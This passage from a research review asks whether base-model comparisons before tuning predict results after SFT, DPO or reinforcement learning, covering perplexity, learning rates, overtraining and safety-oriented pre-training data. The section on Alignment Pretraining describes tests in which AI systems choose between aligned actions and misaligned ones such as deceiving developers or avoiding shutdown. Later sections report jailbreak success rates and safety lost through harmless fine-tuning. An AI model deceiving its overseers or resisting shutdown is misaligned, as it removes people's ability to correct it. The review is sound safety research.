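They also compared Qwen 2.5 Math 7B with versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning. In published results, the tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models went through the two stages, the gap almost disappeared. Only a model trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek R1 kept its lead. A reported gain from tuning may therefore come mostly from familiarity with the task, which another base model could acquire just as easily. However, the 27-point figure relies on scores from different papers, so some of the original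 gap may have come from different test settings.

Wang and Heckel interpret the base model's improvement as a sign of ability it already had. This is more plausible than it would be after SFT on thousands of worked solutions, because the first stage supplies only one known answer. But the second stage trains on hundreds of questions with a majority-vote reward, which could also have taught the model to reason better.

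On GSM8K with a very small model, the method took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while a version that used SFT took 32 times as long. The method is hard to extend to an assistant's other tasks. Wang and Heckel note that a majority vote is a poor reward for code. It would also be a poor reward for a cover letter, because there is no single answer for the samples to match.

### Does one recipe suit every base model?

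Using the same data for every model is fair only if the result does not depend much on which data the experimenter picked. Wang and Heckel tuned Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. If two base models responded differently to those datasets, the choice of dataset could easily determine which one scored higher.

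To find out whether this happens, researchers need to try several recipes on each of several base models. The 2023 Tülu experiments include a useful case, because Wang and colleagues tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on the same 12 datasets and two mixtures. Their results show how often the larger model won:

| Test | 13B better | 7B better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 3 | 1 |
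| ToxiGen | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The same base model came out ahead for chat with all 14 recipes, although some of the margins were tiny. On ToxiGen, the better base model depended on the recipe. The 13B model produced toxic text less often than the 7B model after tuning on the Tülu mixture (0.1% against 10.6%), but much more often after tuning on the human-written mixture (76.9% against 51.8%). A developer who compares safety using one recipe could therefore choose the wrong base model for tuning with another.

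In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tried newer SFT recipes on two base models from different families, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM2 1.7B. They used three datasets and averaged the results on 14 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning and code.

| Base model | Untuned | Orca data | Tülu 3 data | SmolTalk data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 51.4 |
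| SmolLM2 1.7B | 31.1 | 32.4 | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| Gap | 10.6 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 15.9 |

Llama won with every dataset, and both models did best on SmolTalk. The developers of SmolLM2 built SmolTalk for their own model, so data made for one base model can work well on another. But this is a weak test of whether a tuning recipe can change the winner, because Llama is almost five times as large and started more than 10 points ahead.

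Llama also gained more from each dataset than SmolLM2 did, which widened the gap. In the Tülu experiments, by contrast, the largest LLaMA models gained least. Code accounts for part of Llama's larger gain over SmolLM2. With the Tülu 3 data, Llama's HumanEval score rose from 35% to 59%, but SmolLM2's rose only from 0.6% to 1.8%. Code examples may help little when a base model can hardly program.

Djuhera and colleagues also found that changing the data can help one base model and hurt another. They combined about 80,000 highly rated examples from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk, and compared this mixture with a sample of 100,000 from Tülu 3 alone. The new mixture lowered Llama's IFEval score by more than 2 points but raised SmolLM2's. Such effects could easily change which of two base models scores higher when they are only a point or two apart.

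Training settings raise the same problem. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that has run more than 600 tuning experiments to compare datasets, standardises its training to avoid bias from inconsistent set-ups. When the base models differ too, identical settings can also introduce bias, because a learning rate that suits one model may be too high for another. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by trying the same three learning rates on every model and keeping the best for each. They did not search over other settings, such as the size of the LoRA matrices.

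### A fixed recipe is not a fixed budget

Tuning two base models on the same examples takes different amounts of compute if the models differ in size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so tuning Llama 3.1 8B on a dataset takes nearly five times the compute of tuning SmolLM2 1.7B. With the same compute, a developer could train the smaller model on more data or try more settings. A fixed-recipe comparison shows only which model is better after that particular training.

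The amount of tuning can also change the winner. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on a model called 801-30B-A3B, describes how scores grow with the amount of SFT data. For most models they rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount:

*s*(*N*) = *b* + *k* log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

Here *N* is the amount of tuning data, *N*₀ is the amount at the first measurement, *b* is the score at that point, and *k* is the gain from each tenfold increase. Two invented base models, Maple with *b* = 60 and *k* = 4 and Willow with *b* = 54 and *k* = 10, would score as follows:

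| Tuning examples | Maple | Willow |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 68 | 74 |

A trial with 1,000 examples would favour Maple by 6 points, but a developer with 100,000 examples would get a higher score from Willow. To reach a score of 70, Maple would need about 316,000 examples and Willow about 40,000. *No Second Run* reports that the scores of real models can cross in this way. A developer can look for a crossing by testing each candidate at several points during tuning, but scores have a maximum, so a straight-line trend cannot continue indefinitely.

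The 801 team also applied the same SFT to their own base model and several competitors of about the same size. Their model ranked behind Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B and ahead of Qwen 3 30B-A3B and a Nemotron model, both before and after tuning. The team had used their own SFT data to judge their model throughout development, so the data may suit their model better than the others. About 95% of the data is mathematics, science and code, and the rest is instruction following, so the result gives little information about general chat.

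During pre-training, the team applied SFT with the same data to 23 checkpoints of their model. They used two epochs for the 13 earlier checkpoints, which were worse at following instructions, and one epoch for the 10 later ones. The rank correlation between scores before and after tuning was 0.80 in the first group and 0.44 in the second. The untuned scores in the second group were within 1.2 points of one another, so small random differences could easily change their order. The team ran SFT only once per checkpoint, so small differences after tuning are uncertain as well.

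In this run, the amount of pre-training predicted the tuned scores better than the untuned scores did. Ranking the checkpoints by amount of pre-training alone gives a correlation of about 0.96 with the tuned scores in both groups. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average untuned score stayed near 61 while the average after SFT rose from 65.3 to 66.8. A team that watched only the untuned scores might have stopped pre-training too early.

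## Experiments that change the pre-training and keep the tuning fixed

Tuning different developers' base models the same way can show which is better, but rarely why. Some researchers therefore pre-train a set of models themselves, or take checkpoints from a single run, so that they know what differs between the models. They then tune all the models the same way. In several of these experiments, the base model that looked better before tuning did worse afterwards.

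### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng and colleagues made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by training each on another 100 billion tokens. Thirty-five versions each paired one of seven training objectives with one of five learning rates. Ten used other mixtures of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia, and the last five were trained on documents selected by length, labelled with their source, or both.

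The objectives included ordinary next-token prediction, span corruption and prefix language modelling. Span corruption hides short stretches of text and trains the model to fill them in. Prefix language modelling gives the model the start of a text and trains it to predict the rest. The other four objectives combined such tasks.

The team then fine-tuned every version on each test's training questions. Five tests covered commonsense, four covered question answering with a retrieved document, and two covered question answering from memory. The tuning was therefore specific to each test and used no general chat data. For each of the 1,225 pairs of models, the researchers checked whether a probe predicted which model scored higher after tuning. The few-shot probes in this table are test scores from before tuning, with one or five solved examples in the prompt.

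| Probe | Commonsense (% of pairs right) | With retrieved text (%) | From memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, next-token | 33 | 38 | 35 |
| Perplexity, filling gaps | 70 | 62 | 61 |
| Few-shot commonsense | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| Few-shot with retrieved text | 70 | 77 | 70 |
| Few-shot from memory | 44 | 45 | 47 |
| Trained combination of all five | 75 | 73 | 75 |

The model with the better perplexity usually did worse after tuning, so choosing by ordinary perplexity was less accurate than guessing. Always choosing the model with the worse perplexity would have been right on 67% of the commonsense pairs, almost as often as using the best single probe. That rule helps only a developer who knows in advance that the relationship is reversed, and for many other sets of models it is not.

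The trained combination is a classifier that takes the five probe results for two models and predicts which will do better. The researchers trained it on 30 of the models and tested it on the other 20, over 20 random splits. On the same splits, the few-shot test with retrieved text was right on 69%, 72% and 68% of pairs for the three groups of tests. The classifier was about 7 points better on two groups and barely better on the third. It also needs tuned scores from dozens of models to train on. A classifier trained on one group of tests did nearly as well on the others, so a developer could at least reuse it for a new task.

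### What reversed the perplexity ranking

The varied objectives may explain why perplexity can be a poor guide to performance after tuning. Span corruption does not train a model to predict the next token from left to right, so it worsens ordinary perplexity, but earlier research had found that it helps with fine-tuning. The version trained with span corruption at the highest learning rate had the worst perplexity of the 50 but the highest commonsense score after tuning, 75.4.

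However, the individual scores that Zeng and colleagues published show the same reversal among models with a single objective. These are the five versions trained with prefix language modelling on the standard data:

| Learning rate | Inverse perplexity (higher is better) | Commonsense after tuning | With retrieved text | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.394 | 70.0 | 47.8 | 36.3 |
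| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.387 | 70.4 | 47.7 | 36.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.387 | 72.2 | 48.1 | 37.8 |
| 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.386 | 73.2 | 48.5 | 38.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 0.382 | 73.6 | 48.9 | 38.8 |

Raising the learning rate made perplexity worse but improved the tuned scores. Training on narrower mixtures of data had a similar effect. The standard mixture of seven sources gave better perplexity on the Pile, a varied collection of text, than any of the narrower mixtures. But among the prefix models trained at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, the standard mixture led to the lowest commonsense score, 70.4, while the five narrower mixtures led to scores between 72.3 and 72.8.

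Fifteen of the versions were trained only on next-token prediction, as most current base models are. Among these, perplexity ranked only about 30% of pairs correctly on commonsense, excluding ties. The reversal therefore does not depend on unusual objectives. But the 15 scores lie within 2.4 points of one another, so the order of many pairs may be due to chance.

Learning rate may also explain much of the success of the few-shot test with retrieved text. The twelve versions that combined either of the two highest learning rates with an objective other than plain next-token prediction all scored above 42 on it, and no other version scored above 39.1. The test might be less useful for candidates whose learning rates were similar.

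### Close calls and shortlists

Some pairs are much easier to judge than others, which accuracy over all pairs doesn't show. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by the size of the difference after tuning. The classifier and the few-shot test with retrieved text did little better than chance on the group with the smallest differences, but were right about 90% of the time on the group with the largest. Perplexity became less accurate as the difference grew, as expected if it really does tend to rank pairs in the wrong order.

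Mistakes on close pairs matter little, because either model would be nearly as good. The researchers also ranked the models by how many others the classifier predicted each would beat. The best model was always among the top seven for two groups of tests and the top eight for the third. If each ranking covered the 20 models held out for testing, a developer could skip tuning about 60% of the candidates without losing the best one, but tuning only the top-ranked model would be riskier.

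### Perplexity across models of different sizes

In the train-before-test experiments, base models' perplexity before tuning was a good predictor of how they ranked on benchmarks after tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity in bits per byte on Wikipedia, StackExchange and research-paper text from 2025, which none of their models could have seen in training. The ranking of base models by perplexity had an average Kendall's tau of 0.78 with their rankings on 24 benchmarks after tuning. If there are no ties, this means that an average of 89% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

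The choice of tests cannot explain the disagreement. All five commonsense tests that Zeng and colleagues used are among the 24, and agreement with Wikipedia perplexity was even higher on these five, ranging from 0.85 to 0.93. Both teams also tuned each model on the test's own training questions.

The wide range of model sizes in the train-before-test study is the more likely reason. A model with 14 billion parameters usually predicts text better than one with 70 million and also does better after tuning, and differences this large can outweigh the effects of learning rate or data. When every model has one billion parameters and the same starting point, those effects account for most of the remaining differences, and some of them improve perplexity while worsening tuned scores, or the reverse.

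This accounts for both results, but neither study covers the choice many developers face between a few base models of similar size from different organisations. The figure of 0.78 comes from pooling models of all sizes, and the 50 versions probably vary more in learning rate and objective than the models on a developer's shortlist would. Neither study tested chat quality.

The agreement also depends on the text used to measure perplexity. For GSM8K, it was 0.66 with Wikipedia and 0.82 with StackExchange. Instruction tuning weakens the relationship because it tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Among instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51. Midtraining on instruction data could have a similar but milder effect, which would make perplexity less reliable for recent base models.

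A much smaller experiment also found that perplexity was uninformative at a fixed size. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compares models with 16 million parameters, some trained with the data left spread across many computers. Their perplexities differed clearly, but after full fine-tuning their scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, all fell between 50.0 and 53.1, with a slightly negative correlation. Training only the final layer produced a moderate correlation. Full fine-tuning may have given the weaker models enough training to catch up.

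### Pre-training without lowering the learning rate

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, because this reduces the loss, the logarithm of perplexity. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests whether this also improves the model after tuning. The researchers trained models with one and eight billion parameters on the same data, either keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up or lowering it in one of several usual ways. They then applied SFT to each model with the Tülu 3 data, trying a wide range of learning rates.

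This table compares the result from the constant learning rate with the best result from any schedule that lowered the rate. Positive numbers are worse for loss and better for scores.

| Model | Loss before tuning | Average score before tuning | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with midtraining | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with midtraining | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
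| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, then midtraining | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the model pre-trained with a constant learning rate was worse before SFT but better after it. For the 8B model, the increase in loss corresponds to about 14% higher perplexity. The gains after SFT are small, and any one of them could be due to chance, but it is much less likely that all six are.

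A developer who chose among the 8B models with midtraining by their untuned scores could end up with a worse model after tuning. The model that scored highest before tuning had a constant learning rate in pre-training and a falling one in midtraining. It scored 2.1 points higher than the model with a constant rate throughout, but 2.5 points lower after SFT.

This is stronger evidence against relying on perplexity than the 50-version study, because the models in each comparison shared the same data and objective and the tuning was meant to produce an assistant. However, the tuned average combines AlpacaEval with tests of knowledge and other skills, so a higher average does not necessarily mean better chat. The experiments also stopped after SFT, and preference tuning or reinforcement learning might change the result.

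They explain the reversal by sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. Lowering the learning rate lets a model settle where the loss is low but small changes to the weights raise it quickly. SFT changes the weights, so it damages a sharp model more. The models with a falling learning rate ended up two to three times as sharp as the others. Across the schedules for the 1B model, sharpness correlated at −0.71 with the score after SFT, although this is based on only a few models.

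### Longer pre-training and worse tuned models

More pre-training nearly always improves a base model, but Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) reported that it can make the model worse after tuning. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports results for checkpoints of OLMo 1B fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with human preferences. The best learning rate was chosen for each checkpoint, and results were averaged over three runs. The base model kept improving until pre-training ended at 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, however, the final checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC, a science test, than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion tokens. Overall, it was no better than the tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

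The result depended on the kind of tuning and the size of the model. When the researchers trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with more pre-training, but scores on some text tests fell. OLMo 7B showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens. The 1B model had seen about 2,500 tokens per parameter when its tuned scores began to fall. If that ratio determines when the problem starts, it would start at about 17 trillion tokens for a 7B model, but nobody has shown that it does.

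Springer and colleagues propose that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pre-training continues. To test this, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. At first the base model improved faster than this damage grew, so the noisy model improved too. After some point the damage grew faster, and the noisy model got worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

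They also analysed a simple two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If noise of size γ is added to the weights of a network with *d* dimensions, learning a new feature of strength σ changes the noisy network's error by at least

(2*d*γ² − σ)σ

Suppose *d* is 100 and γ is 0.05, so that 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 2 can reduce the error by up to 3. Learning one of strength 0.25 increases the error by at least 0.06, because the noise in that feature adds more error than the feature removes. Late pre-training mostly adds weak features, so it eventually starts to increase the error.

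Tuning with a lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. In the small models, using the learning rate that worked best for the new task prevented overtraining on some tasks and only delayed it on others.

### Token count or learning rate?

The OLMo 1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had seen more tokens and had also been trained at a lower rate. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this confounding factor.

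Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the effect to the falling learning rate "rather than token budget alone". They also found that later checkpoints lost more of their general abilities in fine-tuning, which supports the original observation. Their evidence about the cause comes mainly from SmolLM3 3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it at the end. The model's sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant, then rose quickly when the rate fell. The damage from fine-tuning rose suddenly at the same time. If the number of tokens were the main cause, both should have risen steadily from the start.

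Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. Developers often also change the data mixture at the end of pre-training, which could contribute. All the small models in the 2025 experiments finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile, which complicates the explanation. The longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more tokens from that of low learning rates.

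The 2026 experiments also compared tuning learning rates on four models with about one billion parameters. Among models that fitted the new data equally well, those tuned at a higher rate had lost more of their general abilities. Rofin and colleagues therefore recommend the lowest tuning rate that still gives good results on the new task. They cite compatible findings from two other 2026 papers, by Lin and colleagues, who found that low learning rates in SFT reduce forgetting, and by Watts and colleagues, who found that limiting sharpness in pre-training also reduces it.

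None of this work overturns the original finding, but it suggests the warning applies less widely. A high token count alone is a weak reason to reject a base model, especially a larger one. The 801 team, for instance, saw tuned scores keep rising up to 7 trillion tokens. The work also gives another reason to try several learning rates for tuning in a fixed-recipe comparison. If one candidate's developers lowered the pre-training learning rate to almost nothing and another's did not, the same tuning rate may damage the first model much more. A developer who has checkpoints from before the pre-training rate fell could also include one in the comparison.

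Long pre-training has a related cost for anyone who plans to continue it on new material, such as code. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments on small models and found that the final loss closely followed

*L* = *A* *D*₁^(−α₁) *D*₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log *D*₁) + *E*

Here *D*₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, *D*₂ is the number in the second, and the other symbols are positive constants. A larger *D*₁ gives the second stage a better starting point but makes each additional token less useful. According to the formula, the advantage of a longer first stage disappears when log *D*₂ reaches α₁/α₃. Beyond that point, the less trained model would perform better. Liew and Kato did not study instruction tuning, which uses far less data.

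### Gains that appear only after tuning

*Amuro and Char* (2024) fine-tunes a series of checkpoints from OLMo 1B's pre-training and reports that continued pre-training can also bring gains that appear only after fine-tuning. The later 801 checkpoints showed the same pattern.

Researchers have reported both gains of this kind and the opposite effect, overtraining, in the same model, OLMo 1B. These findings are compatible because pre-training can add knowledge that a base model cannot yet use in a test's format, while also making the model easier to damage. Which effect is larger may depend on the stage of pre-training, the learning rates and the task.

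The evidence for hidden gains comes from few models. *Amuro and Char* considered only English models with public checkpoints that were pre-trained in a single stage on more than a trillion tokens. It also tried RedPajama-INCITE, but that model improved little with tuning, and its 7B version did worse than OLMo 1B, so the paper continued with OLMo alone. Because OLMo was chosen partly for its response to tuning, it is more likely than most models to show gains from it.

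## Experiments on whether pre-training shapes safety after tuning

Pre-training may also affect how safe a model is after tuning. To test this, researchers have pre-trained models on text of varying harmfulness, or on text meant to teach safe behaviour, and then tuned them all the same way.

Their results seem to conflict partly because a single safety score can merge four outcomes: behaviour just after tuning, resistance to jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts, persistence of safe behaviour through later fine-tuning on harmless data, and absence of hazardous knowledge. The last concerns what a model knows, not what it is willing to do. Two models can behave alike just after tuning and still differ widely after further fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

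### A more toxic base model that tuned better

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pre-trained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered collection of web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, making up 0 to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice, then tuned the models with general instruction data (SFT) and general preference data (DPO). An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the models' output on 3,000 prompts sampled from each of two tests, using a scale from 0 to 100.

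| 4chan share | Test | Untuned | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ToxiGen | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 10% | ToxiGen | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |

The base model that scored worse before tuning was the better starting point. Before tuning, it was 8 points behind on ToxiGen and 15 behind on the other test. It led by only about 2 points on each after SFT, but by 11 and 17 points after DPO. All the versions pre-trained with 5 to 20% toxic text did better than the clean one after DPO, and those with 10 and 15% did best.

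DPO hardly changed the clean model. The preference data did not target toxicity, so tuning that did might have narrowed the gap. The models were also small and had little pre-training, and the tests measured toxic text, not refusal of harmful requests.

### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

The proposed explanation starts from the idea that a neural network represents more concepts than its internal space has dimensions. Some concepts therefore have to share directions in that space, which researchers call superposition. If the direction for toxicity is close to the direction for something useful, suppressing one also disturbs the other. Li and colleagues measure this as entanglement:

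*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are direction vectors of length 1. Entanglement is 0 when a concept's direction is at right angles to every other concept's direction, and 1 when it lies along the same line as another's. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the model's internal state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along another concept's direction.

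The researchers first trained tiny models with a four-dimensional internal space on 12 kinds of sequence. The lowest possible average entanglement, with the directions spread as evenly as possible, was √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or 0.43. The measured average was about 0.8 for common sequences. It was higher for rare sequences but fell towards 0.8 as they became more frequent. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps heavily with other concepts.

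Results from the 1B models gave some support for this. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations recognised toxic text slightly more accurately when pre-training had included 4chan posts. The researchers also tried steering, which shifts those activations away from the toxicity direction while the model generates text. Weak steering lowered the ToxiGen score to 36.3 for the clean model and to 16.3 for the model pre-trained on 10% toxic text. Both models lost almost the same small amount of ability to predict ordinary text.

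Steering acts directly on these directions, so this result fits the explanation well. The explanation is less certain for DPO, because the researchers did not show that DPO reduces toxicity in the same way.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pre-training data also contain many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up behaviour from these descriptions. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, removing most text about AI for some models and adding synthetic documents for others. In these documents, AI systems behave well or badly when the stakes are high. The documents made up about 1% of the data when added throughout training.

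Every model then received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO, both based on Olmo 3's recipe. The main test has 2,671 questions that each offer two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, untuned (%) | Misaligned choices, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 |
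| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI, final 1 billion tokens | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Misbehaving AI, final 1 billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 |

The documents about well-behaved AI still had a large effect after tuning, including on 1,503 further questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. On those questions, the tuned model made misaligned choices 29.2% of the time with ordinary web text and 9.6% of the time with the documents included throughout training.

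A second reversal occurred in the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout pre-training, which behaved worse than the ordinary model before tuning but better afterwards. The two models trained on such documents only at a late stage stayed worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for tuning to target, as in the toxic-data experiment, but they have no clear explanation. They trained only one model per condition, so the evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the large benefit from good examples.

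The untuned scores were useful for separating very different models. With three more versions included that combined filtering with the good examples, the untuned and tuned scores agreed on the order of 46 of 55 pairs. Among the six versions with good examples, however, they agreed on only eight of 15 pairs, about as many as guessing would get right. A developer could have used the untuned test to identify these six versions, but would have needed another way to choose among them.

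Choosing between two written options is also a limited test of how a model would behave as an agent.

### Safety that survives harmless fine-tuning

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They rewrote moderately unsafe pages to explain the risks. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into articles about why the behaviour is wrong. In some runs they also inserted a warning tag into unsafe text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and tuned them on the same conversations and safety examples, except that models trained with the tag were also tuned on some tagged examples.

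They report attack success rates, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. On harmful prompts rewritten for base models, the rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-trained one. After the shared tuning it was near zero for both. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, and large differences appeared:

| Pre-training data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning (%) |
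|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6 |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1 |
| With moral education as well | 20.0 |
| With warning tags as well | about 8 |

The paper's main reduction, from 38.8% to 8.4%, is therefore evidence of persistence. A developer who tested these models right after safety tuning would have seen almost no difference. Training on only the safest text did not help and may have made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model needs to be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

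In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, another group (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main comparison by giving the same safety tuning to SafeLM 1.7B, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, and SmolLM2 1.7B, its standard counterpart. Both were safe at first, but after fine-tuning on GSM8K, SmolLM2 became much less safe while SafeLM changed little. However, SafeLM was much weaker on tests of knowledge, commonsense and mathematics, averaging only 27% after tuning. The two models came from separate training runs, so they may also differ in ways unrelated to safety data.

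The later training can also be the next stage of ordinary post-training, rather than training by a customer. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied this case in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from 49 billion tokens into pre-training and trained six versions of it, each on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text. One version got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, which described harmful situations and criticised unsafe replies. All six then received the same SFT, which included safety examples, and the same DPO, which rewarded general helpfulness.

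After SFT, the versions were within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered the average refusal rate for harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version, averaged over three runs. Reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic had a similar side effect, lowering refusal by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 in the safety version. Comparing the two base models only after SFT would have missed these differences.

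The safety version kept more refusals but was not clearly safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' output was. The benefit shrank with longer pre-training. The same 500 million tokens of safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pre-training, 3.0 points after 504 billion and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. A developer would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the original proportion after 4 trillion tokens.

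The order of the data mattered too. When Lu and colleagues trained on safety text and then web text, DPO lowered refusal of XSTest's harmful prompts by 50.7 points. When they reversed the order, DPO lowered it by 34.8 points.

An earlier experiment seems to favour starting sooner. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the data from *Safety Pretraining*, which all five had worked on. They trained models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety data at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. With ordinary sampling, the model that started receiving it at 20% was the safest after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The two findings are compatible because every model given the safety data in this experiment kept receiving it until the end of pre-training.

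### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how filtering pre-training data affects what a model knows. They used a keyword list, sometimes followed by a classifier, to remove biology documents that could help someone cause harm. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

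The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with questions from WMDP. They first dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology set. On a harder version, which scores each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. Even after deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, the filtered models remained more resistant than models with safeguards added after pre-training.

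Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information when it was in the prompt. The experiment did not include instruction tuning, so it does not show how an assistant built on these models would respond to harmful requests.

These findings appear to contradict the experiments in which removing harmful text did not help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects a model's knowledge differently from its tendencies to behave in certain ways. A specific scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never sees them cannot recall it. But a model needs no rare facts to produce an insult or try to help with a crime, so removing examples may not remove the tendency. This hypothesis is plausible, but no experiment has yet tested both kinds of filtering on the same models with the same assistant tuning.

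### Resistance to adversarial prompts

The evidence that pre-training helps against adversarial prompts is weaker. Sam and colleagues used a program to optimise prompts against each of their models. With ordinary sampling, resistance did not clearly depend on when they had introduced the safety data. With SafeBeam, a sampling method that discards continuations likely to lead to the warning tag, the most resistant models were those that started on safety data after 20% or 60% of pre-training.

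In the toxic-data experiment, similar prompts succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% toxic text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With only 200 prompts, the 7.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not report this test for the models tuned with DPO, which had shown the reversal in toxicity.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*. Some adversarial prompts still worked on these models, and they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models did.

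No experiment covers all four outcomes for an assistant:

| Experiment | Just after tuning | Adversarial prompts | Later harmless training | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | yes | only untuned models, with and without steering | no | no |
| Tice and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Maini and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sam and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
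| Lu and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no |
| O'Brien and colleagues | no | yes, for knowledge | yes, for knowledge | yes |

### The case that tuning data decide the score

Several results suggest that the choice of base model matters little for safety compared with the choice of tuning data. In one test, different tuning of the same Olmo 3 base model produced refusal rates from 18% to 84% on harmful prompts. In several of the experiments that gave models the same tuning, models with very different pre-training were almost equal after SFT.

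The choice of safety examples can have a similar effect on different base models. *DataRx* (2026) compares easy and hard safety examples mixed into task-specific fine-tuning. Hard examples consistently led to lower attack success rates in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. Randomly chosen safety examples gave inconsistent results.

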